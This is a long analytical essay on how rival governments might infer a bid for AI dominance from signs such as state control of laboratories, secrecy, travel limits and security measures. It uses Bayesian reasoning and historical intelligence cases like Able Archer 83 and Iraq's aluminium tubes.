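The dispute over how dangerous this became centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. NATO ran the exercise every year, but this time it used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The exercise came at the end of a larger series, in which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The KGB's 1984 catalogue lists both large movements of American troops by air and unusual changes in military communications.

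Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. There was no such alert. The telegram implied that one possible explanation for the reported alert was the countdown to a nuclear first strike.

The strongest evidence that the danger was real is a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to all the American intelligence files. As Jones and colleagues recount, the board found that Warsaw Pact forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November they also suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike, and that the United States might have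 put relations on a "hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, had seen signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the readiness of Western forces. The board thought this was the right decision, though he had made it on instinct.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) draws on archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. East German records support the point about RYAN. In a Stasi document dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, the head of KGB foreign intelligence says there have still been no central decisions about how to detect a surprise attack. The division meant to monitor the indicators did not exist until the following July.

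Those who doubt the scare also note that senior Soviet officials later did not remember Able Archer. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Soviet analysts knew the exercise by the name of the whole series, Autumn Forge (Jones 2013, *The 1983 War Scare*). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who headed the Soviet General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge as one of the most dangerous exercises.

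The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The suspension of flights began four days before the earliest date Gordievsky gave for the telegram, so the telegram cannot have caused it. The Soviet military had its own ways of watching NATO, and flew more than 36 intelligence missions against the exercise. Some commanders probably took precautions against a real attack. There is much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders came close to striking first, or that a checklist nearly led them to do so.

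In May 1984, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and that their talk of one was mostly propaganda. The board later called this overconfident. The analysts knew that the United States would not start a war, and assumed that the Kremlin knew it too. Fischer notes that they also had not compared Soviet actions in detail with what Western forces were doing at the same time. Without that comparison, an analyst cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to act or reacting to something. A government could make the same mistake if it spied on a foreign AI laboratory, the laboratory tightened its security in response, and the government's analysts did not know about the spying.

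### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside cause. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing on fission of any kind. The best-known American researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded from this one sign that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The historian David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

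The silence was strong evidence because it broke a well-known pattern. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery at the end of 1938, so they were unlikely to have lost interest. Flerov also knew the field well enough to be sure that there should have been more papers. Many physicists had left their laboratories to develop radar, but that explained a general decline in physics papers better than the near-disappearance of papers on one exciting subject.

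Even so, American physicists started holding back papers in 1940 largely because Leo Szilard and others feared helping Germany, not to hide a bomb programme. The government did not commit to a full-scale effort until late 1941. A programme did exist by the time Flerov looked, but someone who drew his conclusion from the missing papers in the autumn of 1940 would have mistaken a precaution for a weapons programme.

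Moscow had already heard that a uranium bomb was feasible before Flerov's letter, because Soviet spies had obtained secret British papers reaching that conclusion in the autumn of 1941. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume, and it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The two kinds of evidence supported each other unusually well, since a stolen document and a gap in a library's journals are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. AI companies also publish less than they once did, but an analyst who hopes to repeat Flerov's inference has to allow for a commercial motive for secrecy that was almost absent from fission research in 1940.

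### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed they were for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and more likely to be for artillery rockets, which Iraq had already made from tubes of the same size. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists, but most agencies did not. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view, used the tubes as leading evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, found no such programme and concluded that the tubes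 were probably for rockets.

Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges pointed out that Iraq had tried to buy the tubes secretly and had demanded greater precision than rockets seemed to need. The secrecy was poor evidence because United Nations sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it would have had to hide an order for rocket parts too. The precision was more puzzling, but engineers sometimes ask for more than they need. The analysts had asked whether the purchase was consistent with a nuclear programme, and it was, but it was at least as consistent with making rockets.

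Iraq's past made the centrifuge theory more persuasive. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence suspected, and it denied having made biological weapons until 1995. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again. When they found little direct evidence, many took this as proof of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb criticised them for, in effect, requiring proof that the weapons did not exist.

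This reasoning applies Bayes' rule backwards. Failing to find an expected sign of hidden preparations cannot raise the estimated probability that they exist, though it may hardly lower it when a rival is good at hiding things.

Iraq had other reasons to be secretive. It had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. His guards apparently worried that weapons inspectors would report on his movements. Analysts had good reason to doubt Iraq's denials because it had deceived inspectors before, but they could not tell from that what it was hiding. A state that is secretive about its AI work could likewise be trying to hide how far behind it is.

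### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

By the end of 2021 Russia had around 100,000 troops near Ukraine. It had assembled a similar force that spring and then withdrawn part of it. Commercial satellite pictures showed the new build-up, but governments disagreed about what it meant. The United States and Britain warned of a large-scale invasion. Many French and German officials thought Vladimir Putin was more likely using the troops to extract concessions, and Ukraine's own government played down the danger in public.

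The troops near Ukraine's border could not show whether Russia planned to invade, because a convincing bluff also needs tanks and soldiers. Preparations that took effort but added little to the threat were more useful evidence. In late January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the border. Red blood cells need refrigeration and keep for only about six weeks, so an army has little reason to send them forward unless it expects casualties soon.

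Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose invasion and bluff seem equally likely at first, and a large force would appear in 95 per cent of invasions and 90 per cent of bluffs. Seeing the force raises the probability of invasion only from 50 to 51 per cent. If supplies of fresh blood would appear in 80 per cent of invasions and 10 per cent of bluffs, seeing them as well raises the probability to 89 per cent.

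The KGB had also looked for blood, but it watched donation campaigns in Western cities, which have many ordinary causes. There are far fewer ordinary reasons to place blood supplies beside an army that has already assembled. The sign was still imperfect, because medical units take part in exercises, and a state that knows what its rivals are looking for could send some blood forward as a bluff. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, denied the report soon after it appeared.

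The blood and other medical supplies supported a conclusion that Washington and London had already reached. They had been warning their allies since the autumn, and according to later accounts by American officials, they had secret intelligence about Russia's war plans. Allies who had not seen the most sensitive sources had to decide how far to trust American intelligence, and many remembered that it had been wrong about Iraq.

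In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* why French intelligence had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. It had expected the conquest to have a "monstrous" cost and thought that Russia had other options. The French were largely right about the cost, as Russia failed to take Kyiv and suffered enormous losses, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation.

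## Does government control of AI laboratories point to a bid?

A government taking control of the companies that build the most advanced AI models may be the nearest equivalent, in a bid for AI dominance, to an army gathering at a border. People usually call this nationalization, but a government can control a company without owning it. President Donald Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading American laboratories in an interview described in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Earlier the same year, his administration had threatened to make one of them, Anthropic, supply the armed forces on the government's terms, and had barred foreigners from using its best models.

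An outsider would see the government take control in steps. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each step is under each of the five rival explanations. Nobody has measured these likelihoods, so the entries are inferences from what each motive would require.

| Step | Commercial competition | Protection against theft or attack | Safety caution | Crash programme | Dominance bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
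| Procurement contracts | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| State shareholding | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Emergency production powers | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Licence or veto over new models | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Single national project | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Forced merger of laboratories | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
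| Military command | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

The first row is useless to an analyst because governments buy AI whatever else they are doing. Most of the other rows are evidence against commercial competition, but only military command helps distinguish a bid from a crash programme, and only slightly.

### Contracts and shareholdings

The terms of a contract can be more informative than its existence. In January 2026, according to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A government bidding for dominance would want to remove such limits, but so would an ordinary defence ministry that doesn't want suppliers to decide how it operates.

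Government shareholdings are harder to fit into the five explanations. In June 2026 Trump talked of making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 per cent of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When Trump said in September that he might take stakes, he cited the roughly $60 billion he said the government had made from its 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The most likely motive here is revenue or sharing the gains with voters, neither of which is among the five explanations. An analyst who assumed that one of the five must be true would overestimate the probability of each.

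The size of a stake is also a poor measure of control. The Intel deal gave the American government no seat on the board. In 2021 a company backed by Chinese state funds bought only 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

State funding is a weaker sign of a bid in China than in the United States because the Chinese state funds so many industries. China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025, but the state has also invested heavily in electric cars and solar panels. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. If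 the Chinese government supports most industries it considers important, its support for AI shows only that it considers AI important. A government-appointed director at an American laboratory would be much more unusual, and so better evidence that something had changed.

### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets an American president require companies to put government orders first. Donald Trump used it to get ventilators during the pandemic. In 2023 Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report the results of their safety tests. A president who uses the law on a laboratory therefore shows urgency of some kind, but an analyst has to look at what the government is demanding.

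On 24 February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, as Lawfare reports. On Friday he apparently dropped the threat and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of military systems. He had thus treated Anthropic first as indispensable and then as dangerous. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views. A week later a Pentagon official said the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

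A government relying on Anthropic for a bid would be unlikely to try to drive it out of the defence industry. The episode looks much more like a contract dispute. It is mild evidence against a bid built around Anthropic, though it is little help in judging what the government might be doing with another company.

### Control for the sake of restraint

Some governments and campaigners want power over laboratories to slow them down. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models before release. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models the review covers, with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had decided to share the details only with participating companies. In September a coalition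 letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to release the details and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

The administration soon went beyond voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer released its new models first to a small group whose members the government knew, as the government had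 requested.

This was legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access.

An analyst in Beijing could have seen those weeks as the start of a bid, since the American government was deciding who could use the most powerful models and had shut out every foreigner. But one official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had acted after another company claimed to have got round Mythos's safeguards. The official said the models would have to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that the decision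 was based on the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global.

An outsider could not have checked this explanation on 12 June, but it implied that access would return fairly soon, and it did. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 with extra safeguards. The reversal was better evidence than the original restriction, because a government that wanted these models for a bid would have had little reason to let foreigners use them again.

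Legislation could make such powers permanent. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying advanced systems that have not gone through a federal testing programme. The bill would also have the Energy Department draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. According to Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Anthropic thinks regulators should be able to block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman finds this far too lenient and wants the state to take over the companies to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a worldwide moratorium, or for a single international project to replace national ones.

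Licences, vetoes and bans all put laboratories under the state, but they only let it stop work. A bid for dominance also needs people who can direct research and use the results. A law that forbids everyone, including the government's own agencies, to build superintelligence is evidence against a bid as long as the government obeys it. A ban that exempted military or intelligence work would be different, because it would remove private competitors and leave the state free to continue. An analyst reading such a bill should therefore look for exemptions first.

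### A single national project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the idea of a national project prominent by calling for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its detailed recommendations were milder than that name suggests. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed, but the laboratories could have stayed private. A government might therefore pursue a bid using only the measures in the first and third rows of the table, and an analyst who waited for a formal takeover could miss it.

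*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by two brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, sets out a much fuller plan. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. It covers several possible arrangements, from government contracts to outright nationalization. It calls for a new high-security data centre and for the project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries from the beginning. As AI produced new capabilities that could give the United States more time, the country would use them in offensive operations.

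The brothers fear that China will steal American research or build superintelligence first, which is the usual argument for a crash programme. But they also say that the right project could bring a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage over America's adversaries. A government that adopted this plan would be making a bid, even if its fears were sincere. The study is evidence that some influential Americans would favour a bid, but not that the government does.

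The national project that Washington actually launched is much less alarming. Trump's order announcing the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, and the Energy Department's website describes it as "marshalling the full resources of our nation" to secure technological leadership (Department of Energy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Its stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It will cost $5 billion (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026), far less than the largest technology companies spend on data centres. Its director, Darío Gil, has had to answer reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for it, which suggests that the project does not have the nation's full resources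 behind it.

The projects are mostly ordinary science. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced $159 million for 12 of them, including work on fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and particle accelerators. Universities lead many of them. Yet the announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), repeatedly refers to "Super Intelligence".

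On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have done so unevenly. A foreign service that counted official mentions of superintelligence would have recorded a sudden surge that autumn because of the change in vocabulary, without learning anything about American intentions.

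Chinese documents also need careful reading. Johnson relies heavily on the growing use of the Chinese term for AGI in official plans, but some of these uses are modest. In 2023, for example, Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of "general artificial intelligence" that drew more than 120 companies. Local officials have good reason to use whatever phrase the central government favours.

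Suppose that a genuine national project, with its own laboratories and data centres and the declared goal of superintelligence, would appear in 70 per cent of bids, 60 per cent of crash programmes, 10 per cent of cases of safety caution, 2 per cent of cases of protection and 1 per cent of cases of commercial competition. With the same starting probabilities as in the earlier example of tighter security, seeing such a project raises the probability of a bid from 2 to 11 per cent and that of a crash programme from 14.7 to 70 per cent.

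These figures are invented, but they suggest that a national project would make a bid more likely, though still less likely than not. A rival government that used the earlier threshold of 9.1 per cent would act, and it would be more than six times as likely to be attacking a frightened state as one seeking dominance.

The original Manhattan Project shows why a defensive project is hard to tell from a bid for dominance. The United States began it because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American team searching captured papers in Strasbourg found that the Germans were far from building one. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left it on grounds of conscience. The United States was still at war with Japan, so continuing the project does not prove that its aim had changed. But an observer who had accepted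 the defensive explanation in 1942 would have had to reconsider it.

### Mergers and military command

A forced merger would bring researchers and chips under one management. It would be strong evidence against commercial competition as the explanation, since it would end competition between the merged companies. It would also suggest that officials thought the matter urgent, because the government would risk losing staff and facing years of lawsuits.

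Government control of AI laboratories does not necessarily point to a bid, because a government might merge them for safety. Laboratories that race each other may neglect precautions, and OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it. What the laboratories do after merging would help an analyst tell these explanations apart. A merger for safety should slow the work down, or at least move people and computing power into testing. If the merged laboratory instead trained larger models sooner than its parts had planned to, safety would be an unlikely explanation, and a crash programme or a bid would be more likely.

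Military command is a somewhat better sign of a bid, because officers normally run things they expect to use, but they also guard things. A government that feared sabotage might put soldiers in charge of a data centre's defences while civilians still decided what the computers did. Harris and Harris propose a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, partly to prevent any single person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. An outsider might see only that a general was in charge of the laboratory, and so be unable to tell either arrangement from a bid.

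Civilian control is not very reassuring either. In 1947 the United States transferred its atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission, which then built thousands of nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission, inherited that work and still designs warheads.

### How would Beijing read an American project?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would rationally see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might then attack data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. On this argument, the danger could be avoided only if the rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, the project stayed secret, or the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman think the first condition contradicts the case for racing,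 and that the project would be too large to hide.

A suspicious rival could also find some evidence of a bid in what advocates of a project have said. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reached a similar conclusion after two weeks of conversations in China. The people he met thought China had considerable ability in AI but lacked the money and political will to race. Most did not know what might change this. One suggestion was that a prominent American state project would push China to race fastest, especially if the project's explicit goal was American dominance. This evidence is anecdotal, comes from one trip, and predates much of what both governments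 have since done.

One objection is that a declaration would change little because rivals already regard private AI companies as instruments of the state. American analysts often see Chinese firms this way. Johnson describes China's AI effort, private companies included, as a "single, state-directed project". Harris and Harris suggest that China's infrastructure spending, about $250 billion after adjusting for prices, could be the first decisive move towards a national strategy for superintelligence. Chinese analysts could make the same inference about American companies, particularly after watching the Commerce Department decide who could use Anthropic's models. They can also point to American leaders' statements, such as Trump's announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

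The reply is partly right but probably goes too far. American companies had been racing openly for years when Todd visited, yet the people he spoke to still did not think that China's leaders had responded in kind. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If Beijing already treated OpenAI and Anthropic as a state programme for dominance, it should have reacted more strongly. A declared project would add a budget, a government commitment and a purpose that Chinese officials could not dismiss as advertising. It would also make it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue for moderation.

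### What would matter about a takeover?

The stated purpose of a takeover, who commanded it and whether civilian products continued would be more informative than the takeover itself. A promise that the project is peaceful is weak evidence, but a declared aim of permanent superiority is stronger, because it invites sabotage and a government therefore has good reason not to declare it unless it is serious. Politicians also boast, so the aim is more credible in a budget or a classified order than in a speech. The best evidence of a crash programme rather than a bid for dominance would be an offer to stop if rivals verifiably stopped too. The lack of such an offer would prove little, because verification may be impractical.

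An analyst judging who commands a laboratory should find out who chooses its research and who gets the results first. A general who only guards the buildings is less worrying than a civilian official who can move researchers from commercial work to missile defence or cyberattack.

Civilian products are most informative when they are withdrawn. A government making a bid might well keep them on sale, because they bring in money and make the laboratory look normal. Harris and Harris plan an "offramp" that would eventually pass the benefits of superintelligence to the public. But few companies would willingly give up their customers, so a takeover that ended public access would need an explanation. The government gave one in June 2026, and the models came back within weeks. If it had given no reason and no date for restoring access, and the data centres had kept running at full power, a bid would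 have been much harder to dismiss.

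## Do secrecy and tighter security point to a bid?

A government could begin a bid for dominance without visibly taking over an AI laboratory. Outsiders might see only that the laboratory had stopped publishing, that some of its researchers had disappeared from public view, or that it had hired guards and restricted access to its code. A government making a bid would want all of this, because a rival who learned the laboratory's methods could catch up, and one who learned its purpose might attack it. But an ordinary AI company also has reason to take these measures, because its secrets can be worth billions of dollars and people try to steal them.

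How a developer keeps secrets is therefore more useful evidence than the fact that it keeps them. An analyst would ask how much has become secret, whether the secrecy followed a theft or an accident, and whether outsiders can still find out how dangerous the technology is.

### Classified research and export controls

Once a government classifies research, anyone who knowingly passes it to a person without clearance risks prison. This would help a bidder hide its progress and its plans for the results.

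Governments also classify research for routine reasons. An air force does not publish the weaknesses of its targeting software. The hacking tests in Trump's June 2026 order are presumably classified to protect details of software flaws that criminals could exploit. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons to test whether its models could help somebody build one. Good questions for that test would be dangerous to publish.

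All of these secrets concern a particular use of AI or a particular danger from it. Classifying general methods of training models or automating AI research would be more unusual, because companies need those methods for their ordinary products and employ many foreigners to develop them. It would also break with American policy, which since 1985 has been to leave basic research unrestricted wherever possible. It would probably be a fairly good sign of a state programme, but not of whether that programme was a crash programme or a bid for dominance.

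Even when a government imposes secrecy, its motive might be narrower than a bid for dominance. In 1978 the American government put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, probably because strong ciphers would make foreign messages harder to read. It withdrew the order within months, after protests.

Export controls are milder than classification because they let a state decide which foreigners receive a technology without making it secret at home. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology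 that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

A government preparing a bid would have little use for these exemptions. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets every rival copy it, so a bidder would probably stop open-source releases first. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep valuable technology from leaking to American firms. Officials would still learn a good deal from it about what each company has. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. If officials kept approving most open-source releases but began refusing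 any that described automated research, their choices would be much more informative than the draft.

### Papers that stop appearing

Flerov's inference from the missing fission papers works poorly for AI, because companies stopped publishing key methods for commercial reasons before any government told them to. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Google reportedly decided that year to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported that by 2025 Google's DeepMind laboratory was delaying some papers on generative AI for six months.

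Former OpenAI employees have described the same change. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in 2024 and complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Neither account suggests that a government was behind the change. If lobbyists help decide what is published, the company is more likely to be worried about its reputation or regulation than about foreign spies.

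The decline is hard to measure because outsiders can't count the papers that a laboratory wrote but didn't publish. The closest proxy is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be because the researchers revised the questions, and the index covers disclosure about finished models, not research papers.

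The individual scores also show that much of this secrecy need not be strategic. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scores zero on disclosing the instructions it gives the people who produce its training data, and zero on disclosing how those people are paid and protected. A rival country's military planners would learn almost nothing from either disclosure. OpenAI may want to avoid criticism, or may not think the questions worth answering.

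Some invented numbers illustrate how much weaker Flerov's inference has become. If the silence he noticed had a 90 per cent chance of appearing with a bomb programme and a 5 per cent chance without one, its likelihood ratio was 18, which would raise a 2 per cent suspicion to 27 per cent. If an AI company has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its best methods secret when it is part of a bid and 90 per cent when it is not, the ratio is about 1.06, which would raise the same suspicion to only 2.1 per cent.

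A change in what a laboratory still publishes would be better evidence. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has built much of its reputation on detailed papers and open models, so if it abruptly stopped releasing them, that would break a pattern, unlike another vague report from OpenAI. DeepSeek could also have stopped because it had found something it wanted to sell. It would be stranger still if several competing companies stopped writing about the same narrow subject in the same month, since competitors do not normally coordinate what they withhold.

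In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. A company that hides its training methods but still publishes tests of its models' dangerous abilities fits that prediction. If it stopped publishing safety research too, commercial motives would explain its secrecy less well, because safety results seldom help a competitor build a better product. But those results can embarrass the company or reveal how capable its models are.

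### Researchers who disappear or may not travel

Secret weapons programmes have often removed people from public view. Physicists who joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos gave a post-office box as their address, and the Soviet Union did not publicly name Sergei Korolev, its chief rocket designer, until he died in 1966. A state bidding for AI dominance might hide its researchers in similar ways, both to conceal who was working on what and to stop foreigners from recruiting or questioning them.

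A single researcher's disappearance is nearly worthless as a sign of a bid, because people fall ill, have children, get rich or join companies that dislike publicity. If each of 200 leading researchers had a 5 per cent chance of going quiet in any year for such reasons, about ten would do so every year. Several disappearances from one team are stronger evidence. At the same rate, four or more members of a specialist team of eight would go quiet in the same year only about once in 2,700 years if their decisions were independent. But researchers often follow a respected colleague to a new firm, so their decisions are rarely independent, and the analyst has to find out where the missing members went.

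Travel limits are easier to see, and China has imposed several. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Since early 2026 the authorities have restricted foreign travel by prominent AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In September they began requiring the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking to get Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad.

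That month China also brought in exit bans for people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that might threaten "industrial or technological security" (quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). The broad wording alarmed ordinary citizens and foreign businesses, few of whom presumably had anything to do with AI.

The reported motive is fear of losing people and technology. Bloomberg's sources said that officials grew more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. The sale cannot explain the advice of March 2025, which came months earlier, but it could explain why the rules became stricter. China has also restricted travel by some leading researchers for years, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v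 tujino* (2026), a report in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor.

The list of people affected at least mildly supports the innocent explanation. It includes well-known founders and the heads of commercial firms, the people most likely to receive an offer from abroad. A secret project would need a narrower group, chosen for what they knew, many of them obscure. Restricting families' travel makes emigration harder but does little to hide a project, because a spouse who stays in China can still notice that an engineer has moved to a guarded site.

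If Beijing were collecting people for a bid, specialists in one subject who face travel limits should eventually also leave their companies together, stop publishing, and stop appearing at conferences inside China. A researcher who is barred from flying to San Francisco but still gives talks in Shanghai and answers foreign colleagues' questions about safety is probably not part of a hidden programme. Bloomberg's sources expect the list to grow whatever its purpose, so a longer list would not by itself point to a bid.

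### Sudden security measures

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it. In a bid for dominance, the theft would do more harm, because it might wipe out the lead the plan depended on. Protection against theft is also the best-documented explanation for secrecy and tighter security. In March 2024, U.S. prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

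The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a five-level standard for protecting model weights in 2024. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. RAND thought the highest level would take years to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. Laboratories have their own reasons to reach higher levels. Customers want assurance, European law requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, and several companies have promised to raise their security as their models become more dangerous.

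Such promises help an analyst predict when security will rise. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. It had published the policy behind this in 2023, so an outsider who knew the policy had little reason to be surprised. A similar change with no new model, published rule or known incident would be harder to explain.

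OpenAI's measures in 2025 are more ambiguous. That July, the Financial Times reported that the company had begun to check fingerprints at some doors, keep important systems offline, block internet connections unless staff had approved them, and limit knowledge of sensitive projects to small groups. OpenAI had started tightening security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

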